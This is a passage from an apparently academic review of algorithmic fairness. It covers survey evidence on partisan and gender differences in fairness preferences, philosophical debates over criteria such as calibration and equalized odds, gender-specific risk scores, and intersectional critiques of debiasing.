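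The size of the disadvantage affected Republicans' preferences less than Democrats'. On average, Republicans still preferred equal treatment at a 20-point disparity. The results therefore do not show what Mourali and colleagues write in their discussion, that conservatives preferred equal impact once inequality was large enough.

A simple formula helps to separate these effects. Suppose a person chooses equal impact when

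$$k + bG - cL > 0$$

where $G$ is the gap between groups under equal treatment, $L$ is the accuracy loss, $b$ and $c$ are the weights the person gives to each, and $k$ is a general leaning towards equal impact. In the first study, $c$ was about the same in both parties, $b$ was somewhat smaller for Republicans, and $k$ differed a great deal. A low $k$ could come from a belief that decisions should never depend on group membership, from distrust of whoever makes the adjustment, or from a reaction to the algorithms' names.

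Mourali and colleagues suggest that self-interest may explain why women favoured equal impact more than men did, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Women were the disadvantaged group in only about a third of the first study's choices, so self-interest alone would have to produce a gap of about 39 points in those choices to yield the 13-point average. Party may also explain some of the gender gap, because American women vote Democratic more often than men do and the researchers estimated the gender and party gaps in separate models.

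### Algorithms that favour marginalised groups

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, took accuracy out of the question. They ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans in total, one about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews and one about an algorithm that recommends defendants for release on bail. Each participant read one of four descriptions, chosen at random:

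- The algorithm treated people with similar qualifications or criminal records alike, whatever their group.
- Among similar people, it favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination.
- Among similar people, it favoured groups that had historically been privileged.
- The description left out how the algorithm treated different groups.

Participants then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it, on seven-point scales. In hiring, the algorithm that treated everyone alike scored 1.2 points higher for fairness than the one that favoured marginalised groups, which scored 0.9 points higher than the one that favoured privileged groups. In the bail experiment, people gave both kinds of favouritism about equally low ratings.

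Liberals and conservatives gave similar ratings to the algorithm that ignored group membership. In hiring, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups, and the worse they rated the one that favoured privileged groups. Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals saw favouring marginalised groups as positively as treating everyone alike, while conservatives saw it as no fairer than favouring privileged groups.

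Their statistical comparisons support only part of this conclusion. With each step towards the liberal end of a five-point scale, support for favouring marginalised groups rose by 0.55 points relative to support for favouring privileged ones, or about 2.2 points across the whole scale. Relative to support for treating everyone alike, it rose by only 0.14 points per step, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that liberals care more than conservatives about which groups an algorithm favours.

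In the bail experiment, political leaning made no significant difference to how people compared the algorithms, although the pattern looked similar. Race did make a difference, with participants who were not white rating the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups about one point higher than white participants did. Lima and colleagues suggest that Americans associate injustice in criminal courts mainly with race. But they analysed the two experiments separately, so the contrast between hiring and bail could also be due to chance.

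Gender made no significant difference in either experiment, unlike in Mourali and colleagues' studies. This may be because the descriptions did not specify which groups the algorithm favoured, and most participants do not seem to have thought of women.

About a third of the participants first read two paragraphs explaining that companies or courts had long discriminated against marginalised groups and that the effects persist. This text did not change their ratings of any algorithm, but in the bail experiment it lowered their ratings of the bail system itself by about half a point. Those participants seem to have accepted some of what they read without concluding that an algorithm should compensate for the discrimination. The hiring experiment is a weaker test because Lima and colleagues recruited the other participants a week before those who read the text.

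### Beliefs about who is marginalised

Lima and colleagues also asked participants which groups they thought of as historically marginalised. About 82% named racial minorities, 23% named women or men, 16% named people with low incomes and 13% named LGBTQ+ people. Liberals were more likely to name racial, gender and LGBTQ+ groups. In the hiring experiment, each step towards the liberal end of the scale multiplied the odds of naming a racial group by about 1.6, so the odds for the most liberal participants were about six times those for the most conservative. Women and non-binary people had about three times men's odds of naming a gender group. (The text also says that liberals in the hiring experiment named low-income groups more often, but the regression shows no such difference.)

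Lima and colleagues see these beliefs as a source of the political split. Two people may agree that an algorithm should help those whom employers have wronged, but judge it differently because one has Black Americans in mind and the other has nobody in particular. Their disagreement would then be mainly about facts. However, Lima and colleagues did not test how much of the split these beliefs explain, and someone who leaves a group off a list may still think it is marginalised.

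Kuhn and Osaki (2022) tested a similar explanation for human decisions in *When is Discrimination Unfair?*, and their results count against it. They asked 642 Americans to rate how fair it is for an employer to turn down an equally qualified applicant because of race, from −3 (very unfair) to 3 (very fair). Conservatives rated these decisions as slightly more fair than unfair, whether the rejected applicant was Black or white. Moderates and liberals rated them as unfair, and 0.79 points less fair when the applicant was Black than when the applicant was white.

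Participants also compared the economic opportunities of Black and white Americans. On a scale where −3 meant that Black people have much less opportunity, liberals averaged −1.4 and conservatives −0.2. But this difference did not explain the gap in fairness ratings. Among participants who answered −3, conservatives still rated discrimination against Black applicants at about +0.5, while moderates and liberals strongly opposed it. Kuhn and Osaki conclude that conservatives apply the same rules regardless of race, while moderates and liberals combine such rules with a special concern for the poorer group.

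They also cite an experiment in which Haaland and Roth gave people information that narrowed the partisan gap in beliefs about Black Americans' opportunities, but not the gap in support for policies to help Black Americans. Lima and colleagues' text about past injustice was similarly ineffective, so beliefs about who is marginalised probably explain only part of the political split.

Conservatives' tolerance in Kuhn and Osaki's study is surprising, given how poorly Lima and colleagues' participants rated algorithms that favour the privileged. The employers' reasons in the scenarios may have mattered. Some employers acted on their own dislike or on hearsay, while others wanted to keep prejudiced customers or relied on good statistics about productivity. Conservatives rated decisions based on dislike or hearsay 0.87 points less fair than the others, and the gap was 0.95 points among moderates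 and liberals, so both groups penalised weaker reasons about equally.

### Judging inputs, criteria and error rates

Political groups can also differ in how fair they find an algorithm while agreeing on what would make it fairer. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans how fair it would be to use each of eight facts about a defendant in bail decisions. On a seven-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.24 points with each of the four steps from very liberal to very conservative. But all groups ranked the facts in nearly the same order, with the current charge and adult record near the top and age, gender and race at the bottom.

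Conservatives rated the use of race slightly fairer than liberals did, although everyone rated it low. A stronger objection to using race at all is therefore unlikely to explain why conservatives preferred equal treatment in Mourali and colleagues' studies. The purpose of using race may matter more. A bail algorithm that used race as a predictor could raise Black defendants' risk scores, whereas an equal impact algorithm takes group membership into account to help the disadvantaged group. Gender had little effect in this study, except that men rated the use of race about a quarter of a point fairer than others did.

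Few surveys have let people choose among formal fairness criteria, and their results conflict. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) review the earlier surveys. Srivastava and colleagues found that 100 people mostly picked demographic parity for predicting crime and skin cancer. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people about predicting child maltreatment and found a slight preference for equalized odds. Equalized odds was also popular among the 258 people Sengewald and colleagues surveyed about recruitment.

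Sasaki and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. Respondents chose among demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and selecting the same number of people from each group. Americans and Japanese most often chose equal opportunity, the French equal numbers, and the Chinese equalized odds, although the Chinese choice varied with the scenario. Answers differed most by country and only a little by gender, with men leaning slightly towards demographic parity and women towards equalized odds. The researchers did not ask about political views.

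These results are fragile because many respondents did not understand the options. Sasaki and colleagues kept only people who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left 284 of the 1,000 Americans and 241 of the 1,000 French. Someone guessing at random among four answers to each question would have about an 11% chance of passing. The English questionnaire, as printed in the appendix, also mistakenly uses the definition of "equal numbers" for demographic parity. Only 30% of the Americans chose the same criterion in all three scenarios, which covered hiring, student art awards and employee awards.

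Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, showed people error rates rather than the names of fairness criteria. About 9,000 Americans each compared ten pairs of decision-makers, either human or algorithmic, who decided whether to release defendants before trial or approve loans. For each decision-maker, respondents saw the resulting crime or default rate and the false positive rates for white people and for minorities. A false positive here is a person wrongly jailed or refused a loan.

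Respondents gave the least weight to whether the two groups had equal false positive rates. In the pretrial scenario, closing a 20-point gap between those rates raised a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by about 4 percentage points, no more than lowering both rates by 3 points did. Respondents gave the most weight to the crime rate. Democrats and Republicans ranked these factors in broadly the same order, but Democrats gave more weight to errors against minorities than to errors against white people, while Republicans weighed the two equally.

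When Bansak and Paulson asked directly about priorities, about a quarter of respondents ranked equal false positive rates first, more than ranked low false positive rates first, but respondents' choices did not match these stated priorities. They may support equality more in theory than in practice, or they may have given the answer they thought was expected. The display may also have contributed, because respondents had to subtract one rate from the other to see the gap, whereas Mourali and colleagues told respondents what it was. But people who took longer over the survey or had a college degree gave the gap no more weight than others did.

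### Who answered, and what they could choose

All these surveys asked about hypothetical cases, so respondents' choices had no consequences for them, such as losing a loan. Most respondents were volunteers on websites that pay people to take surveys. Mourali and colleagues matched their first sample to the American population by age, gender and ethnicity but not by party, and the samples used by Lima and colleagues and by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues leaned liberal. The mix of parties in a sample affects overall support more than the difference between the parties, because overall support depends on how many members of each party take part. Still, Republicans who volunteer for online research may differ from other Republicans.

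Mourali and colleagues also offered only algorithms, so respondents who would rather have a person decide had to pick an algorithm anyway. That preference varies by party. In Bansak and Paulson's pretrial scenario, Republicans chose the human over an equally good algorithm by 12.7 points, and Democrats by 4.5. *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) found a similar divide in a nationally representative survey of American parents about how schools should allocate scarce tutoring. Liberal parents preferred algorithms, while conservative parents preferred to rely on what counsellors and parents know about a child.

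The surveys provide very little evidence about people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Lima and colleagues had 172 Black participants spread over two experiments and four descriptions, or about 21 per description in each experiment, perhaps 11 of them women. An average rating from 11 people has a margin of error of about one point on these scales, nearly as large as the difference between favouring marginalised groups and treating everyone alike. Mourali and colleagues had 250 Black respondents in their first study, who chose equal impact more often than white respondents (66% compared with 54%), but they report gender and ethnicity separately. The disadvantaged group in their scenarios was women, people of colour or people with disabilities, but never women of colour in particular. Crenshaw criticised the courts for this single-axis approach.

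*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) asked people to choose between ways of monitoring a system for unfairness while protecting their privacy. Respondents who were Black, women or non-binary cared more than others about how the monitoring would use their data. An audit of small groups depends on these people's consent to share their data, so it may fail if the auditor cannot explain what the data are for.

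### Average preference and principle

Mourali and colleagues' studies show that Democrats choose equal impact more often when everything in the scenario is taken together. The studies are much weaker evidence that the parties disagree about what makes a decision fair, because equal treatment always came with higher accuracy and equal impact always came with a loss. A person who cares only about accuracy and a person who objects to any adjustment for group membership would both choose equal treatment every time.

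Mourali and colleagues measured agreement with some principles directly, on a five-point scale. Each additional point of agreement that a just society looks after people in need more than doubled the odds of choosing equal impact. Each additional point of agreement that rewards should follow contributions cut those odds by 44%. These views probably differ by party, but the researchers analysed them separately from party and did not test how much of the party gap they explain.

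The other studies suggest a narrower disagreement in principle, over whether an error against a disadvantaged group is worse than the same error against anyone else. Republicans gave equal weight to errors against white people and minorities, and conservatives judged discrimination against Black applicants and white applicants equally. Democrats, and moderates and liberals in Kuhn and Osaki's study, gave more weight to harm done to the disadvantaged group. In Lima and colleagues' hiring experiment, liberals likewise distinguished more sharply between favouring marginalised groups and favouring privileged ones.

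That disagreement could produce much of the party gap even if nobody objected to adjusting for group membership. In Mourali and colleagues' second study, the equal impact algorithm moved ten wrong refusals from women to men and left the bank with more bad loans. Someone who counts every wrong refusal equally would see no benefit, only more bad loans. A better test would offer an equal impact algorithm that reduces wrong refusals of women without adding any for men or lowering accuracy. If Republicans still chose equal treatment, the most likely reason would be that they object to the adjustment itself.

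## The philosophical arguments over which criterion to choose

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system must fail some fairness criteria, so it matters which ones fairness requires. Some philosophers argue that only calibration could be a requirement. Others treat unequal error rates as a sign of injustice, and still others object to any criterion that uses past records as its standard. Part of the dispute is about facts, such as how closely arrest records reflect who commits crimes, and better evidence could narrow that part.

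### The coin argument

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) looked for a prediction so plainly fair that any criterion it violates cannot be a requirement of fairness. In his example, everyone is randomly given a weighted coin and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, and the obvious method is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above one half.

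Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The table shows the results if the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
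| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but everything below the first row differs. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the criteria at once, but don't guarantee it. Room A has lower error rates because most of its coins have a probability of heads far from one half, which makes them easy to predict, while all of room B's coins are close to one half. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this infra-marginality in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Error rates depend on how far people are from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same threshold.

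The argument has three premises:

1. If a criterion is a requirement of fairness, no perfectly fair prediction violates it.
2. Reading the labels is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
3. Reading the labels violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, including demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity.

None of the ten is therefore a requirement of fairness. The argument doesn't rule out calibration, which Hedden supports separately by arguing that without it, the same score would be evidence of different probabilities for people in different groups. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, and Corbett-Davies and Goel show why with the example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that wants to avoid minority borrowers could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore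 their income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants in each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet reliable borrowers in high-risk neighbourhoods get no loans.

Critics have mostly asked whether people are enough like coins. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, point out that a coin's label describes that coin, and someone could work it out by tossing the coin many times. Nobody can release the same defendant many times, so a defendant's risk score comes from what other, similar defendants did. They argue that this gives the defendant a complaint the coin holder lacks, because people have a right to be treated as individuals, although other considerations can outweigh that right. A score based on other people's behaviour might then be fair only if it meets a further condition, such as equalized odds.

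This reply exposes a gap in the coin argument but doesn't prove that fairness requires equalized odds. Hedden also has a version of the argument that avoids the gap. In this version, any calibrated algorithm, including one that predicts reoffending from other people's records, can replace the coins, and the people it scores are sent to the two rooms at random. Error rates may again differ between the rooms, but it would still be strange to say that the algorithm was unfair to someone because of their room.

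The random assignment to rooms is the weaker part of the comparison. If chance sent thousands of people to each room instead of 20, the rooms' error rates would be almost the same. A large gap between large groups therefore has some cause other than chance, and if the groups are women and men, or Black and white defendants, that cause may be an injustice. Hedden can accept this, because he allows that violating a criterion may be evidence of unfairness and denies only that it is unfair in itself.

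Others doubt that fairness requires even calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes an employer's hiring judgments unfairly biased, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others, so no example on either side generalises. For the same reason, the coin example proves only that equalized odds is not always required, and a court would need a further argument before ignoring it.

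### Belief, action and error rates

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, begins by distinguishing what to believe from what to do. If COMPAS is equally precise for Black and white defendants, a judge knows how strongly to believe that someone labelled high risk will reoffend. But Hellman considers equal precision the wrong kind of measure for fairness, because fairness usually concerns how people treat one another.

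Hellman gives more weight to the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which shows whether a tool tends to err towards caution or leniency. In ProPublica's data on COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool erred towards caution with Black defendants and towards leniency with white ones. Hellman considers this difference a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, but she does not call it unfair in itself.

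An unequal ratio can be a false alarm. The ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though nobody has wronged anyone. More generally, a single threshold tends to produce more false positives and fewer false negatives in the group with the higher base rate, whatever the reason for that base rate. An unequal ratio is a good reason to investigate where the data came from, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether the groups differ because of past discrimination or for an innocent reason.

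Hellman's argument also needs a sharper line between belief and action than there is. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an algorithm predicts that 50% of women and 47% of men will succeed on parole. The figure for women is correct, but far fewer than 47% of men succeed. Officials who notice this may start to discount predictions of success for men, so that a difference in what the prediction means leads them to treat men and women differently.

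Some philosophers hold that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. Hedden alludes to a 1995 incident in which the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman there mistook him for a staff member and asked him to fetch her coat. If most Black men in the building worked there, her guess had some statistical support, but many people would still object to the belief as well as the request.

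Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, connect two rival fairness criteria to different complaints. Under certain conditions, equal error rates are equivalent to freedom from envy, and predictive parity is equivalent to freedom from prejudice. A Black defendant who will not reoffend has reason to envy a similar white defendant who is half as likely to be wrongly flagged as high-risk. Prejudice concerns how others see people after the decision. If 82% of the blue applicants a bank approves repay their loans and only 67% of the green ones do, other lenders have a reason to trust a green borrower less. A decision-maker usually cannot address both complaints, so someone more worried about one has a reason to choose the matching criterion.

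### Two assumptions about the data

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces much of the disagreement to assumptions about data. Decision-makers care about qualities they can't observe directly, called constructs. A college may want students with grit, for example, but it sees only their answers to a questionnaire. To infer constructs from records like these, people make one of two assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the records describe people accurately. "We're all equal" means that the groups have the same distribution of the construct, so differences in the records reflect biased measurement or unequal circumstances.

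The two assumptions lead to incompatible policies. If the records are accurate, a college can be fair to individuals by treating applicants with similar records similarly, and making the groups' results match would be unfair to some applicants. If the groups are really alike and the records are distorted, treating similar records similarly passes the distortion on, and the college can remove it by making the groups' results match.

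Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, extended this to the standard criteria. They object to what they call disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap in decisions is larger than the gap in the construct. With $Y'$ for the construct and two groups $a$ and $b$, a yes-or-no decision amplifies a disparity if

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid b)| > |P(Y'=1 \mid a) - P(Y'=1 \mid b)|$$

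The bank with blue and green applicants has a gap of 10 points in approval rates and 20 points in recorded repayment rates. If its records are accurate, the bank has not amplified the difference between the groups. Equalized odds guarantees this, because it makes the approval gap equal to the repayment gap multiplied by $TPR - FPR$, which cannot exceed 1. But if blue and green applicants are in fact equally reliable, the real gap is zero, and only demographic parity avoids amplifying it.

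Predictive parity offers no protection under either assumption. Suppose the bank approved 90% of blue applicants and 10% of green ones, and that in each group 62.5% of the approved applicants and 37.5% of the refused ones would repay. The base rates are still 60% and 40%, and predictive parity holds, but approval rates differ by 80 points while repayment rates differ by only 20. Yeom and Tschantz take this as a reason to prefer equalized odds. Their argument should persuade people who already think that a gap in approvals must be justified by a matching gap in merit. Northpointe's defenders, who care about what a score means, need not accept that premise.

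Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, so Yeom and Tschantz also allow for a mixture. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded gap is real, the decisions should satisfy

$$\text{gap in decisions} \le \alpha \times \text{recorded gap}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is demographic parity. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the bank is allowed a gap of up to 10 points, which is the gap it has. A wrong guess about whether the records are accurate causes problems either way. If the bank enforces demographic parity when its records are accurate, its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, cannot exceed 90%, however good its model is. If it relies on equalized odds when the records exaggerate the difference, it can amplify the real gap.

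"We're all equal" can express a moral view instead of a factual one. Friedler and colleagues note that someone may believe that groups differ in achievement today but hold that the differences come from circumstances outside people's control, such as a bad local school, and should not count. They describe one college that wants the applicants who have achieved most by the time they apply, another that wants those with the greatest potential at birth, and a third that wants to admit applicants from different social classes at about the same rate. Evidence that an entrance exam is accurate might change the first college's policy, but it would give the third no reason to change.

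### Criteria that a perfect copy of the past would meet

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) call a fairness criterion bias preserving if a system that perfectly reproduced its records would always satisfy it, and bias transforming if such a system could fail it. Of 20 criteria in a 2018 review, 13 are bias preserving, including equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. Demographic parity is bias transforming, because a system that perfectly reproduced its records would fail it whenever base rates differ between groups. Another example is conditional demographic parity, which compares approval rates only among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary.

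Wachter and colleagues argue that past decisions were often unjust, and that a criterion cannot reveal this injustice if a perfect copy of those decisions would satisfy it. They conclude that anyone who relies on such a criterion is treating the status quo as a neutral baseline and must justify doing so. They accept that this argument will not persuade a reader who sees nothing wrong with existing inequality.

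The test also shows which conflicts better prediction could remove. Equalized odds and predictive parity conflict only over how to distribute mistakes, so a model that made none would satisfy both. Demographic parity would still conflict with them, so someone who wants equal approval rates would still disagree with someone who wants decisions to follow the records.

The criticism that a fairness criterion "preserves" past patterns is stronger for some records than for others. A firm's promotion records show its managers' choices, so a model that reproduced those choices perfectly would repeat any prejudice behind them. A hospital's cancer records, by contrast, show who had the disease. If one group has more cancer because it lives near polluting factories, the difference is unjust, but the hospital helps that group by predicting its cancer risk accurately. Loan records fall in between, since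 they show who defaulted, but some borrowers may have defaulted partly because employers underpaid them or lenders overcharged them.

Bias-transforming criteria can do harm too. Wachter and colleagues warn that enforcing demographic parity in lending could lead lenders to give loans to people who earn too little to repay them, and that the resulting bankruptcies would deepen the inequality. Conditional demographic parity avoids some of this harm by comparing applicants with similar salaries, but whoever chooses the condition has a lot of power over the result. If an employer has underpaid women for years, comparing them only with men on the same salary will hide the effect of that underpayment on their loans.

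### The gender-blind risk score

Female defendants are usually less likely to commit future violence than male defendants with comparable records. A risk score that ignores gender therefore overstates women's risk, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, and may lead judges to treat women too harshly. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use gender-specific tools for this reason.

The error can be shown with a hypothetical court that has 1,000 defendants, 800 men and 200 women, all with the same criminal record. If released, 50% of the men and 30% of the women would reoffend, or 460 people in all. A risk score based only on the record must therefore be 46% for everyone. The court detains anyone whose score is above 40%.

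| | Gender-blind score | Gender-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Score for men | 46% | 50% |
| Score for women | 46% | 30% |
| Defendants the court detains | All 1,000 | The 800 men |
| Women detained who would not reoffend | 140 | 0 |
| Women released who would reoffend | 0 | 60 |

The gender-blind score meets the formula for equal treatment because a woman and a man with the same record get the same decision. It also meets demographic parity and equalized odds because the court detains everyone in this example. Only calibration reveals its fault, since a score of 46% means a 50% risk for a man and a 30% risk for a woman. The gender-specific score is calibrated but violates equal treatment, and its false positive rates are 100% for men and 0% for women.

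"Equal treatment" could mean the same decision for people with the same record, or the same decision for people with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer the second. They recommend making the risk estimates as accurate as possible, using gender if it helps, and then applying one threshold to everyone. Hedden leans the same way in a variant of his coin example, where the coins have no labels but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. A calibrated score has to take the room into account, and Hedden would give up blindness if it conflicted with calibration.

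A man in the hypothetical court can object that the judge would have released a woman with the same record, and that he isn't responsible for the statistics about other men. This complaint about not being treated as an individual has some force. But a woman can make the same kind of complaint about the gender-blind score, because the court detains her because of what men with her record did. Ignoring gender pools her with a larger group, which doesn't make the court's judgment of her any more individual.

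*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a police force whose policy recognises that gender-based violence drives some women's offending. The paper infers that models whose features do not capture coercion and vulnerability may misjudge women's risk. Including such features might explain part of the difference between women and men, so that gender itself would add less to the prediction.

The same reasoning is much more controversial when applied to race. If Black defendants are rearrested more often than white defendants with the same record, a race-specific score would raise Black defendants' estimated risk. Someone can consistently accept gender-specific scores and reject race-specific ones, but needs a reason for the distinction. One reason is that arrests can exaggerate Black defendants' risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for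 the same low-level offences, such as minor drug use. Another reason is that a state that has oppressed a group may have a moral duty not to use membership of that group as grounds for detaining people, even if the statistics are accurate.

Hellman proposes a narrower use of race. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. A model that knew each defendant's race could then count unstable housing only against white defendants, instead of adding points for race itself. This would protect Black defendants from a misleading feature.

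### Four sources of disagreement

Two people who favour different criteria may disagree about the facts behind the data, how much equality matters relative to accuracy or merit, which groups count, or who has the right to decide. Evidence helps most with disagreements about the facts. Researchers can compare arrest records with surveys of crime victims, or predict arrests for violent crime, which Corbett-Davies and Goel report are less prone to distortion than arrests for minor offences. Such work could narrow the plausible range of $\alpha$ for a particular set of records, but the exact figure will remain unknown because nobody can observe every crime. Nor would it persuade someone who holds "we're all equal" as a moral principle.

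A bank can measure how many more loans would default under demographic parity and how many more people in each group would get a loan, but these measurements can't settle whether the trade-off is worth making. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of bias favour the decision-maker because they define bias as a departure from maximum profit. Under such definitions, a lender could pass every test of bias while the wealth gap between its Black and white customers kept growing. He wants researchers to measure how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

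This dispute is also partly empirical. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a single threshold, arguing that it often serves the welfare of every group, but they accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. Economists could study whether such standards would have that effect, but not how much profit a bank should give up for a more equal society.

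People don't worry about unequal error rates between Hedden's two rooms because no one has been oppressed for being in either room. Historical research can show that employers or courts have mistreated a group, and audits can show that a gap persists, but people still have to decide whether poverty or a strong regional accent deserves the same protection as race. They also have to decide whether a group itself can be treated unfairly or only its members can. The answer matters when a policy helps women on average but harms some of them.

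Mathematics helps least with the disagreement over who has the authority to choose a fairness criterion. In Möller (2024), *Can AI be fair?*, the philosopher and computer scientist Erich Prem calls the choice between meanings of fairness a political question, but observes that developers usually make it themselves because politicians give them no guidance. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) stresses that judgments of fairness depend on context and concludes that a fixed formula cannot fully replace them and arguably should not. Wachter and colleagues would have developers publish the conditions they choose, alongside summary statistics, so that regulators and the people affected could challenge them. Surveys can show whom the public would trust with the choice, but they cannot give anyone the right to make it.

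### Reform beyond the single decision

Ben Green argued in 2022 that reformers can escape the dilemma by looking beyond the single decision. The impossibility theorems apply to one decision, such as whether to detain a defendant, and assume that the groups' base rates and the consequences of a mistake are fixed, but legislators can change both. If better schools, jobs and policing made the groups' reoffending rates equal, the criteria would no longer have to conflict.

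Changing the consequences of a high-risk label works faster. In Chouldechova's sentencing example, if the label adds 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend get about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. If the label added only two months, the difference would be less than two weeks, even though the false positive rates would be just as unequal.

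Hedden reaches a related conclusion through an analogy with congestion pricing. A charge for driving in a city at rush hour reduces congestion but takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. The city could exempt them, which would complicate the scheme, or keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. Hedden prefers the tax cut because one policy need not solve two problems. Similarly, he would often leave an accurate algorithm alone and address injustice through reparations, criminal justice reform or the tax system.

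Judges have to sentence defendants now and can't wait for wider reforms. Voters may reject reparations, and a company that sells risk scores can't change the tax code. Hedden grants this, and thinks that when such reforms aren't possible, there can be good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm even if its predictions are fair. But abandoning an algorithm doesn't avoid the choice between fairness criteria, because the people who replace it can also make more errors about one group than another. When Amsterdam dropped its welfare model, caseworkers took over the work again, and by the city's own figures they wrongly flagged women more often than men.

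## What intersectional gender research says about debiasing

Most scholars in intersectional gender research accept that debiasing can shrink a measured gap between groups. They object that closing that gap leaves racism and sexism as they were, and that someone has already decided which groups appear in the data. Their alternatives include designing systems with the people affected, and sometimes not using a system at all. Researchers have hardly tested whether these alternatives lead to people being treated better.

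### Attributes and oppression

Most computer scientists treat intersectional fairness as subgroup fairness. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Kong (2022) objects that this definition is about attributes rather than oppression, which is the concern of intersectionality. In her view, Black women suffer because racism and sexism shape what it means to be Black and a woman, not because they have those two attributes.

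The distinction changes where an engineer looks for the cause of a problem. Kong applies it to the face-analysis products in Gender Shades, which made the most errors on darker-skinned women. One likely cause is that the training photographs showed few such women, but Kong asks why. The shortage can arise without anyone intending harm. The online workers who collect and label the images may unthinkingly treat white or male faces as typical human faces, and they risk a ban from the platform if they ignore a client's instructions. Teams made up mostly of white men may then overlook the shortage, and technology companies rarely hire people trained in gender or ethnic studies who might notice it.

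The three companies in that audit released better versions within seven months, too short a time for this labour market to have changed much. An attribute-based fix can therefore work for a narrow fault. Whether it helps the women concerned depends on what the software is used for. Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, point to its use in mass surveillance and predictive policing. They doubt that a Black woman whom the police have racially profiled would care about more equal error rates if she had little chance to contest an error. More accurate software might also make it easier to watch her. If the same software only unlocked her phone, the improvement would plainly help her.

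### Which groups count

Kong also argues that subgroup criteria face a dilemma. If an engineer protects every combination of attributes, the groups shrink towards single individuals, and the criterion no longer addresses Black women in particular. Protecting only some groups requires someone to choose them, and an arbitrary choice repeats the gerrymandering that subgroup criteria are supposed to prevent.

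The methods of Kearns and colleagues and of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in effect exclude very small groups. Kong objects that a group may be rare in the data because of the oppression it faces, so excluding small groups can leave out the people with the strongest complaint. She is right about the risk, but nobody can reliably estimate an error rate from three people. The exclusion does the most harm when a developer reports that a system is fair to everyone without disclosing that some groups were too small to check.

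Kong imagines a company that trains a hiring model on 25 years of its own records. The company rarely promoted Asian women, so the model ranks them low. It also ranks Asian men with American citizenship and West Coast degrees below Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees, because fewer men in the first group did well there. This raises the question of whether those men need protection too. The gap in the data could be equally large in both cases, but racism and sexism may well explain the women's record, while the men's may be a coincidence.

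A theory of oppression can provide a reason to stop dividing groups into smaller ones, while statistics alone cannot. But people then have to agree on who is oppressed, and in Lima and colleagues' surveys, liberals and conservatives named different groups.

### Parity and privilege

Kong argues that equal selection rates can be unfair. In her example, 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy. If the programme admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman. Kong thinks it may need to admit two or all three of the women, because the discipline has long discouraged Black women from applying. She cites a 2016 estimate that only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States.

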